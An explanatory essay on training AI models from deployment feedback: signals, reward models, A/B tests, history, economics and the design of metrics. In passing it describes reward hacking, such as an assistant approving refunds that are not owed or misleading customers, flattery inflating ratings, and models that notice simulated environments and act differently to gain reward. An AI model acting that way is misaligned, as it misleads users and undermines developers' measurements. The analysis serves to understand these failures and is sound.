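# Training AI systems on what happens after deployment: the loop from live use to reward to new release

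## What the loop is and the terms needed to follow it

A developer can keep training an AI model after releasing it. The developer records what people do with the model's answers, uses the records to work out which answers served people well, trains the model toward answers of that kind, tests the result and releases it in place of the old version. This cycle, called the *deployment loop*, repeats as people use the new version and generate new records.

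The loop uses *signal*, meaning any recorded event in real use that carries information about how well the model did. Some signal is *explicit feedback*, a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written complaint. Much more of it is *implicit feedback*, user behaviour the developer interprets as a judgement, such as keeping a suggested edit, rephrasing a question or leaving.

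### One turn of the loop, with invented numbers

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers questions about refunds. In one week it answers 1,000 questions, and 300 customers later reopen their cases. The shop treats a reopened case as a sign that the answer failed, so it scores those 300 answers 0 and the other 700 answers 1, for an average of 0.70. Engineers then use the 300 answers as negative examples, adjusting the model to make similar answers less likely. They release the new version and count reopened cases again.

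Most of the field's vocabulary fits somewhere in this story. The model is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$ a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The score is the *reward*, $r$. Training tries to raise the average reward over the questions that customers ask and the answers that the policy gives:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

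The answers in this average come from the policy itself, which causes problems when the policy changes. Once the engineers have changed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), last week's 1,000 answers belong to a different policy. They are still informative, but some are answers that the new version would no longer give. Data from the version now in training is called *on-policy data*. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the strict sense requires data from the exact current form of the model, but people who work on preference training often use the term for anything from the same edition of the model.

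The shop also learns the reward only for the answer the customer saw, so nobody knows whether other wording would have kept the case closed. To fill this gap, developers can train a *reward model* on the 1,000 scored answers to predict the reward for answers no customer has read. Its predictions reflect whatever customers happened to react to, sensible or not. Developers can instead use a *judge*, a language model instructed to score answers against written criteria, such as whether they give the correct deadline for returns. Its scores don't reflect anything missing from those criteria.

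Training produces *checkpoints*, saved versions of the weights that engineers can test or release. To find out whether a checkpoint is better, the shop runs an *A/B test*, sending each new customer at random to the old version or the new one. Simply comparing this week's count with last week's could mislead, because the weeks may differ. Refund questions after a holiday, for example, are not like those before it. If 300 of 1,000 customers reopen their case with the old version and 240 of 1,000 with the new, the drop is 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so the true improvement is plausibly between 2 and 10 points. With so few customers, a true improvement of only 2 points would be hard to tell from chance.

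Even a solid drop in reopened cases may not mean that the new version is better. It might have reached 240 by approving refunds that the shop does not owe, or by telling customers that reopening a case delays their payment. Either would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure. The signal can also be wrong without reward hacking. A customer may reopen a case out of annoyance after the assistant rightly refuses a request, and a customer the assistant misled may give up and shop elsewhere, which counts as a success because the case stays closed.

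Developers can retrain a model in more than one way. Zhou, in a series on training methods published by O'Reilly, distinguishes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and gets feedback on which were better or worse, from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good behaviour. Some recent methods don't use a separate score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes a logged conversation, shows the model the user's follow-up message, and compares its original response with how it would have responded had it known the follow-up. The difference serves as the training signal, so the method needs no reward model or preference labels. It is still part of a deployment loop if the developer releases the retrained model and collects new conversations from it, but running it once on an archive of old chats covers only the training step.

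### Three neighbours of the loop

The loop is different from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT, though people often confuse the two. Lambert describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The shop can use identical machinery for the last step, but its judgements come from a different source. RLHF usually relies on paid annotators, who compare answers to a prompt in which they have no stake, whereas the shop's customer reopens the case because the money has not arrived. Annotators have the advantage that they can rank several answers to the same prompt and follow written guidelines.

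The boundary is blurred in practice. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) points out that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, already combined real users' inputs with labels from experts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes social chat models at Meta for which trained annotators supplied the main reward and user behaviour supplied only a supplementary signal. Unlike a single round of paid labelling before launch, Meta's process is still a deployment loop, because each release generates the conversations that annotators judge for the next one, and A/B tests on users measure the result.

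Training in simulated environments is another related method, and it is the main one for coding models. The developer copies a software project, sets a task, lets the model work on it and scores the result automatically. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of Cursor's coding model by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that this has worked very well because a computer is comparatively easy to simulate. The user is much harder to simulate. A developer can have a second language model play the user, but any errors in how that model represents users then affect the training. In the refund example, a simulated customer would make the complaints that the second model predicts, which may differ from those of real customers. An advantage of simulation is that failed attempts don't inconvenience anyone, and Cursor uses both simulation and training on live use.

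A product that stores memories about a user can appear to learn even though its model's weights stay the same. In BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, one module condenses a user's message into a short note, for example that the user has a black cat. Another module later retrieves the note and adds it to the text the model reads before replying (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). If the note is deleted, the effect disappears. Similarly, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that a model may improve its answer while the user's feedback is in the text it reads, but that the improvement does not last once the feedback is removed. Training carries corrections, including mistaken ones, over to other customers, whereas a memory would confine them to one account.

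### Where the loop came from

The loop is older than today's chat assistants. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) presented the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that picked one option from a short list, such as which article to put at the top of the MSN home page. Its work had four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy.

To explore is to choose at random some of the time, and MSN's setting did so for 33% of decisions. Without exploration the system would gather clicks only on articles that it already favoured, and no quantity of such data would show that a neglected article does better. The log then records the context $x$ (what the system knows about the reader), the action $a$ (the article), the reward $r$ (click or no click) and the probability $p$ with which the system chose that article. The last entry is the clever part, because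 it lets engineers estimate how some other policy $\pi$ would have performed without ever showing it to readers:

$$\text{ips}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}\, \frac{r_t}{p_t}$$

The formula keeps only the $N$ logged decisions where $\pi$ would have picked the same article, and divides each reward by the probability that the article was shown. A click on an article that had a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts as ten clicks, to make up for the nine times in ten when readers saw something else. One log can be used to test any number of policies this way, as long as every option had some chance of appearing.

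Learning and deployment ran automatically, and a new model reached MSN's servers every five minutes. In a two-week experiment on one segment of the page, the click rate was more than 25% higher than with the editors' own ordering. Policies went out of date quickly. One that Agarwal and colleagues trained on a single day and did not update got 73% of a fresh policy's click rate the next day and 46% the day after. People still did a lot by hand. Editors selected the candidate articles and could lock a story in place, and engineers decided what information about readers the system used and what counted as reward. Another early deployment, closer to the refund example, pointed customers to solutions for technical problems and gave a large negative reward whenever someone asked for human help, but its results were too preliminary to report. Both systems chose among articles or solutions that people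 had already written.

Dialogue researchers applied the same idea to chatbots. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated during each conversation how satisfied the other person was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the chatbot saved the person's reply as an example to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and saved the answer as a different kind of training example. It collected these examples automatically, without anyone inspecting or cleaning them, and adding them improved the chatbot however much conventional training data it started with. However, the satisfaction estimate relied on ratings that the researchers had bought from crowdworkers, retraining was periodic, and the "users" were themselves crowdworkers told to chat.

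*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) collected dialogue from unpaid players of a fantasy role-playing game. More than 13,000 players talked with characters voiced by a model, over three rounds of collecting data, retraining and redeploying. When tested on picking the real next line in players' conversations from 20 candidates, the model scored 81.6% in the first round, 84.6% in the second and 87.6% in the third. Each line of dialogue cost about a fifth of the crowdsourcing price, and all of that money was spent on advertising the game. The software also compared versions in live use by assigning models to players at random and recording how often they chose to play on. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but players left them more often, apparently because those models were duller. The researchers still vetted the settings, characters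 and possible replies for offensive content, and decided when to close a round and retrain.

Their model learned by copying the players' lines, which works only when the person and the machine have the same kind of role. A customer's message about a late refund doesn't show an assistant how to reply, so an assistant needs feedback on its own answers. BlenderBot 3 collected this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each message and a menu of reasons for a thumbs-down. Its designers called this continual learning, but they explained in a footnote on the first page that the model would be trained in successive large batches and would not update online. The feedback was collected automatically, but to build the successor, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label a sample of the messages. They trained a reward model on those labels and the users' feedback, and worked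 out how to avoid learning from people who were trying to corrupt the bot. BlenderBot 3x completed the loop once, about ten months after BlenderBot 3 launched, and evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, against 85.3% for the old model.

### How long a turn takes

One cycle of the loop now takes from hours to months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, Cursor's tool for suggesting edits as a programmer types. It said most other providers release a new model every few months. Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks, can get a new version every five hours. Meta's social chat models went through fifteen versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or roughly one every six weeks.

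Engineering explains part of this spread, but the time feedback takes to arrive also limits how fast the loop can run. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested edit within moments, and most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. A customer may wait a week before reopening a refund case, and until then the shop can't tell whether the assistant's answer was good. The Decision Service handled a smaller version of this problem by waiting a fixed period after every decision, ten minutes at MSN, before learning from it, so that articles with quick clicks gained no advantage over those with slow ones. The refund assistant would need the same rule with a wait of days, and training or releasing models faster would not shorten that wait.

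## Deciding whether the loop is worth building

A shop that has to wait a week to learn whether its refund answers worked could instead pay annotators to judge the answers, train the model on simulated customers, or wait for another company to release a better general model and switch to that. The case for a deployment loop rests on three claims: live use matches the conditions the model will face, users supply judgements more cheaply than annotators do, and the advantage compounds because a better product draws more use, which yields more data for improving the product. Some of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a shop's records could be realistic and cheap but still give it no lasting lead over a competitor.

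### Why users are harder to simulate than computers

Copying a programmer's computer takes a lot of engineering, but engineers can tell when the copy is good enough for a given command, because the command gives the same output as on the original. They can also reset the copy and set the same task again. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, described the work in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. GitHub, where programmers share code, has a very large number of projects to practise on, and a model can install the software each one needs. Cursor built its own system for starting very large numbers of virtual machines (computers imitated in software) at short notice.

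They have no such check for a simulated person. A programmer who asks for a faster search page knows which customers complained, who will review the change and how much untidy code the team will tolerate, but includes almost none of this in the request. A language model simulating the programmer has to make up these details.

Even good copies of computers cause problems, because a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, according to Cassano. He said it then behaves differently than in production and tries tricks that earn more reward. He gave no figures on how often this happens. When it does, the simulated score overstates how well the model will serve users. Training on live use removes the fake environment, but the model can still hack the reward.

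One drawback of live training is that developers can't replay a real request. In simulation, they have the model attempt the same task many times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer, mentioned 16 or 128 attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.75. A simple version of the method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so each success counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75, and training favours whatever the successful attempts did differently. A real request yields only one attempt, so developers can't tell from a failure whether the answer was poor or the request was nearly impossible. *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) describes the move to live workflows as removing a simulation problem and creating a harder learning problem.

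A loop also needs a reasonably good model to start with. As Cassano pointed out, people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches its model to reason and use tools in simulation before any user sees it.

Developers have already made a lot of progress with simulation. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit major gains in capability to developers using more computing power for reinforcement learning. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, considered whether models might excel at everything people can put into a training environment and still disappoint in real work. He thought a lasting gap of this kind was unlikely, because skills learned through reinforcement learning already carry over to new tasks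 to some extent. If he is right, realism is most valuable where the outcome depends on things only the user knows.

### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more ambitious case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that training on human examples and human ratings limits what models can achieve. Experts usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement", so a model can't discover a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by judging a cake recipe after eating the cake rather than after only reading the recipe.

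Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error. This is good evidence for learning from consequences, but not for learning from deployment, because AlphaProof had no users. It practised against software that can check any proof automatically, as often as needed, which is closer to the simulated coding tasks than to a refund desk.

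Most deployed systems lack such a checker. *Echo* (2026) makes this point about agents that carry out tasks in real workplaces. They gather vast experience, but no program can check whether what they did met the user's true aim. Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of measurable quantities, and list dozens, including profit, sales and likes. But an assistant could raise several of those by misleading customers. To address this, they propose a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit each user's goal, and that is gradually corrected using the user's reported satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of automatic learning. Because the corrections depend on user satisfaction, the scheme fixes only the mistakes that users notice and mind. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that it can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have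 fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. Sutton also now has a commercial stake in the argument. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents of this kind.

In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel connects the argument more directly to deployment. Patel's central idea is that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. Coding meets both conditions. Buying something on Amazon is easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout, and Patel thinks this helps explain why models learned to use websites more slowly than they learned to code. Developers can build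 imitation websites, but not imitation court cases or elections, which take months to produce a result and can't be rerun. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that almost none of this work improves the model, even though it reveals what people want and where the model fails.

Patel also raises the most serious objection, which is that changing a model's weights takes a great deal of data. Cursor's Tab learns one thing, which edits programmers accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. A single company's sessions might teach a new employee a lot, but there are too few of them to retrain a model in the same way. So existing loops are worst at learning the knowledge that seems most specific to deployment, such as how one organisation works.

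One option is to keep such knowledge in a memory without changing the weights. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, took this view in reply to an earlier essay by Patel, calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Patel answers that this kind of memory takes up a lot of space. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token it saw in training, about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, years of work can't fit in working memory, but a shop's refund policy fits easily. A memory is usually the better choice for knowledge that is short and easy to write down.

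### What a user's judgement costs

The fantasy role-playing game showed that players can supply dialogue for a model to copy more cheaply than crowdworkers, but judgements of a model's answers are a different product. A reopened case costs almost nothing to record, but it is a less reliable judgement than a trained annotator's. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the shop's answers are good, and that a signal is right with probability $p$ whether the answer is good or bad. The fraction of favourable signals is then

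$$m = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

If the true share of good answers, $q$, rises by 10 percentage points, the measured share, $m$, rises by only $2p-1$ times as much, where $p$ is the chance that a judgement is right. That is 8 points for an annotator who is right 90% of the time, and 2 points for customer signals that are right 60% of the time. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so when about half the answers are good, the shop needs roughly $(8/2)^2 = 16$ customer signals to match one annotation. At a dollar per annotation and a cent per signal, the customer signals still cost only about a sixth as much.

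This calculation assumes that errors in the signal are random, but they are often systematic. For example, some customers reopen a case because the shop rightly refused a refund. Collecting more of this feedback only makes the shop more certain of the wrong conclusion. Annotators have biases too, but the developer can at least rewrite their guidelines. BlenderBot 3x and Meta's later chat models both kept paid labels alongside the signal from users.

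Besides recording, the developer also has to pay for obtaining permission, filtering out abuse and running live tests. Much of that work is the same for a thousand users as for a million, so the saving per judgement grows with traffic.

It may be better to compare users with automatic rewards than with annotators. Dzhulgakov recommends rewards that a computer can produce without human input, and would have experts write tasks and scoring criteria instead of scoring attempts. Where an automatic test or a judge can distinguish good answers from bad, it matters little that users are cheaper than annotators. User feedback is worth collecting when it provides information the other sources don't, such as whether the money arrived.

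### Whether the advantage compounds

Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) argues that a lead will compound once models learn from deployment, because the best model will attract the most demanding work, learn from it and pull further ahead. Labs will feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner, since they lose a month of learning for every month they keep a model private. They may subsidise customers who share their sessions. Customers will hesitate to replace a model that has spent months learning their business, as they would an experienced employee.

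Eight months earlier, Patel (2025) had argued nearly the reverse in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel expected returns to diminish, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal on the job, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps seeing almost nothing the others had missed. Patel also expected competitors to copy any breakthrough in how to learn from use, and argued that earlier supposed flywheels, including user engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition between labs.

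Simple arithmetic shows how diminishing returns limit a lead. Suppose that a model's error rate has a floor $E_0$ that no amount of usage data can remove, and that the rest falls with the square root of the number of records $n$:

$$E(n) = E_0 + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A rival with a quarter of the data has twice the error above the floor. If the floor is 5% and the error with a million records is 2 percentage points above it, the two companies' error rates change as follows while both grow at the same rate.

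| Leader's records | Rival's records | Leader's error | Rival's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250,000 | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
| 4 million | 1 million | 6% | 7% | 1 point |
| 16 million | 4 million | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |

The rival always has twice the leader's avoidable error, but users experience the gap in the last column, which keeps shrinking. Even if the rival stopped at 250,000 records and the leader kept adding them without limit, the gap could never exceed 4 points. The rival could also close the gap by switching to a better general model. With a floor of 3%, it would match the leader's 7% in the first row with a quarter of the data.

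Web search is the best place to look for real figures, because search engines have learned from their users' clicks for over two decades. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) took 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Early and late searchers may differ, so they counted only changes in clicking that they could trace to Bing putting a different page on top. The click rate rose roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. Going from 1 search to 5,000 added 6.1 percentage points, and going from 300 to 1,900 added 1.5. They estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

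A small company may gain much more. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues persuaded Cliqz, a small German search engine, to keep its algorithm fixed and produce results using from 0.1% to 100% of its usage data. People who didn't know where the results came from then rated a sample. For popular searches, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz's results were clearly worse than Google's and still improving at 100% of the data.

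The two findings are compatible because Bing already has so much data that each addition helps less, while Cliqz saw most rare searches about once a week. For a developer considering a loop, the number of records matters less than how they are spread across tasks. More records of the same few questions soon stop helping, but a product that receives many unusual requests can keep improving from each one, though slowly.

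Compounding also requires that better quality attract more users, and the evidence for this from search is weak. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 people and paid some of Google's users to try Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed that quality was worse, but Bing's share of their later searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be nothing or as much as 9 points. Combining this result with their estimates of returns to data, Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google would have 88.9% of the market if Bing could use Google's data. They call this estimate speculative. Familiarity made a bigger difference, as a third of the people who accepted $10 to try Bing chose to keep it.

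Klein and colleagues are more worried about data. They draw on a theory by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. A challenger with little data expects the leader to copy any improvement at lower cost, so it doesn't invest, and the leader can then invest less too. In this theory the data advantage lasts, but users see less improvement. Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary but not sufficient for competition in search. The EU's Digital Markets Act already reflects a similar view by letting rival search engines request query data from dominant ones.

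Users may respond more to quality in AI products than in search because, as Patel notes, a programmer can start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. That would strengthen the loop for whoever leads, but also let a rival with a better model take the users away quickly. Switching would become harder if models learned from each customer separately. Economists call this within-user learning, as distinct from across-user learning, which pools everyone's data. Klein and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright's 2023 model of both. The Cliqz experiment used unpersonalised results, so it can't show how strong lock-in from within-user learning would be.

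### Microsoft's "signals loop"

Microsoft argues that an AI product's lasting advantage will come from how well its models learn from use, a process it calls the "signals loop". It makes this argument in a post promoting Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building such loops, and uses its own products as examples. Microsoft reports that the latest models in Dragon Copilot, an assistant that writes clinical notes for doctors, outperform base models by about 50%, but doesn't specify the measure. The team had also trained the model on a repository of clinical data before adding customer feedback, so the figure doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

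The second example is weaker and provides little evidence about learning from deployment. Microsoft reports that after an update, programmers kept over 30% more of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested. But Microsoft trained the new model on 400,000 samples of public code and on hand-crafted synthetic data, not on records of people using Copilot, and the update also changed the interface.

### When to build and when to buy

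A loop makes most sense when a product has heavy traffic on similar tasks, outcomes arrive quickly and are easy to interpret, and the developer controls both the model and the product. Cursor's Tab meets all three conditions. The developer needs this control to record what users do, send some of them a new version, and withdraw it if it fails. A company that uses a model through another firm's interface may be able to log outcomes, but it can't change the weights unless the supplier allows it.

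Cost can be another reason to build the loop. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor wants to use all of that space for software engineering inside its own product, which lets it serve a smaller and cheaper model than the general ones it competes with. He advises companies to train their own models if they use a lot of AI and have a product to optimise against. Dzhulgakov recommends this to every application company, but his company, Fireworks, sells the infrastructure for it.

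The refund shop is a poor candidate for the loop. It would need about 8,000 customers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2 percentage points from its 30% rate of reopened cases, at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,000 questions a week, a single test would take sixteen weeks. By then, other companies may well have released better general models, and the shop could try one on its old questions in an afternoon. It would do better to buy the strongest model it can afford, put its refund policy in the text the model reads, and have staff review the failures.

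General models also have the advantage when requests vary widely, when success takes months to appear, or when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In the last case, a loop can do harm because it trains the model on users' mistaken judgments.

Many developers can run a loop and still benefit from new general models. Cursor and Meta have both measured gains from their loops in live tests, and Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi 2.5, a model with public weights. The Dragon Copilot team tests new general models as they appear and switches when the gain is large enough. Switching discards the weights that the old loop trained, but a developer can still use its records of what users needed, and the tests built from them, with the new model. A company unsure whether to build a loop could sensibly start by collecting such records and building tests from them, since these also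 help it choose which model to buy.

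## Choosing and recording the signal

The refund shop chose reopened cases as its signal because its software already recorded them. The shop could instead ask customers to rate each answer, read what they write next, check whether the refund arrived, or count how many shop there again. A coding tool can check whether the programmer keeps the code it wrote.

| Signal | How often it occurs | How soon it arrives | Which response it concerns | How well it tracks the user's need |
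|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Rarely | Within seconds | Clear | Gives the opinion of the few who rate, often before they have used the answer |
| Edits kept or undone | For almost every suggestion | Seconds for acceptance, days or more for survival | Clear, if the log follows each line | Well if the user checks the code, badly otherwise |
| Follow-up messages | Often, if the conversation continues | Seconds to minutes | Usually the latest response, sometimes an earlier one | In detail, though a new wish can look like a complaint |
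| Task outcomes | Once per task, if someone records them | Minutes to weeks | Unclear when the task took many steps | Most closely |
| Return visits | Once per user in each period | Days to weeks | Unclear | Loosely, because habit and price matter too |

Signals that arrive late, especially return visits, often cover many responses at once. A customer who asks forty questions in a month and never comes back provides one outcome for all forty answers, and may have left because of prices. People may also stay when quality drops, as the Bing experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested.

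Users produce some signals even when they only read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers who were asking chatbots questions. A reward model that saw only the text correctly guessed which of two responses a worker preferred 55% of the time. Using the workers' behaviour raised this to 64%. The mouse data were more informative than the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long responses. A developer who used this signal as a reward might therefore reward longer responses.

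### Who gives ratings

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Love reactions in Meta's assistant are even rarer, at about 0.1%. Developers could ask for ratings more often, but frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

A popular product collects plenty of ratings even at these rates, but the people who rate may not be typical, and the model's style can affect who rates. Suppose a developer's model gives 10,000 answers in a plain style, which satisfies 80% of users, and 10,000 in a flattering style, which satisfies 70%. Dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time in both cases, always negatively. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time for the plain style but 2% for the flattering one, because flattery makes them want to be nice in return.

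| | Plain style | Flattering style |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 140 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 90 |
| Positive share of ratings | 57% | 61% |

Going by the ratings, the developer would choose the flattering style, which leaves 1,000 more people dissatisfied. To see why, let $q$ be the share of users who are satisfied, $a$ the share of satisfied users who rate, and $b$ the share of dissatisfied users who rate. Then

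$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The developer wants to know the first factor, which is 4 for the plain style and 2.33 for the flattering one. But flattery doubles the second factor from 1/3 to 2/3, so the flattering style has the higher product.

Counting thumbs-downs per answer, including unrated answers, correctly ranks the plain style (60 per 10,000) above the flattering one (90) here. This works only because dissatisfied users are equally likely to complain about either style. If flattery made them more reluctant to complain, so that 2% did instead of 3%, both styles would get 60.

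Asking a random sample of users is safer. If the developer asked 500 users of each style and all of them replied, the 10-point gap in satisfaction would have a standard error of less than 3 points. But many won't reply, so the developer should check whether the reply rate differs between the styles.

Missing data can distort other signals as well. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, and used a language model to rate each session's success from 0 to 100. The average was 73.2. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without reaching the dataset, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. If 30% of all sessions were missing in this way, the average would be 51.2.

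### Making a signal harder to satisfy cheaply

A signal can also mislead because it is too easy to earn. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its code-completion tool, for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, which measures how much of the suggested text stays in the final code.

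Suppose one model suggests 5 characters at a time, and programmers accept and keep 60% of its suggestions. Another suggests 60 characters at a time, and programmers accept 30% of its suggestions but later delete a third of the accepted text. The first model has twice the acceptance rate, but it contributes only 300 lasting characters per 100 suggestions, compared with 1,200 for the second.

Under the newer measure, a tiny suggestion adds little, and one the programmer accepts and then deletes adds nothing. The two measures can still improve together. GitHub reports that its newer model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The model also responded with 35% less delay, which may account for part of both gains.

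The weakness of counting characters is that it rewards length. When GitHub trained its model with reinforcement learning, an early version wrote overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to penalise the unnecessary ones. A reward based on retained characters could encourage the same padding, since a programmer may not bother to delete a harmless comment.

Cursor uses a similar measure for its coding agent. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The intervals have to be fixed because older code has had more time to be deleted.

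Code can also survive because nobody looked at it closely. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The rate was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 55.9% in sessions where the human and the agent both contributed. But code from the first group introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automated scanner. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny. If so, a developer who rewarded survival alone would tend to reward code that users had checked less carefully.

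Acceptance also depends on who the users are. In a study of tens of thousands of its users, Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. An agent's acceptance rate could therefore rise because more senior developers started using it. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions get a similar mix of users.

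Task outcomes are harder to game, but the developer still has to decide what to count. Many coding tasks end in a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. According to Cursor, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents in June 2026 led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns. Maintainers merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longest conversations. The longest conversations therefore did worse per pull request but much better per conversation. Roughly 47% or more of them produced a merged change, compared with about 22% of one-turn conversations. An agent rewarded for the merge rate per pull request could also raise that rate by proposing only easy changes.

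Merging doesn't prove quality either. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests generated by Anthropic's Claude Code, but leaves open whether quality holds up over the following months.

### Feedback in the user's next message

A follow-up message can be more useful than a rating because it often explains what went wrong. At Cursor, a language model reads users' replies to the agent. Heule and Katz consider it a strong sign of success when the user moves on to the next feature, and a reliable sign of failure when the user pastes in a stack trace, the error report a program prints when it crashes.

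Earlier chatbot research used cruder signals. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) labelled a chatbot's message as good based on features of the person's later replies, such as length or joy. This method may suit social conversation, but a long reply to a refund assistant is more likely to be a complaint.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, measured how often users give feedback on an answer without being asked. They read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of these conversations. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out an error and how to fix it in 18, pointed out an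 error without a fix in 13, and praised the answer in only 9.

They then used a language model, Mixtral, to find such feedback automatically. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, 58 of the 134 passages it marked were correct, a precision of 0.43. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 0.58. From 334,319 conversations it extracted 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for every positive one.

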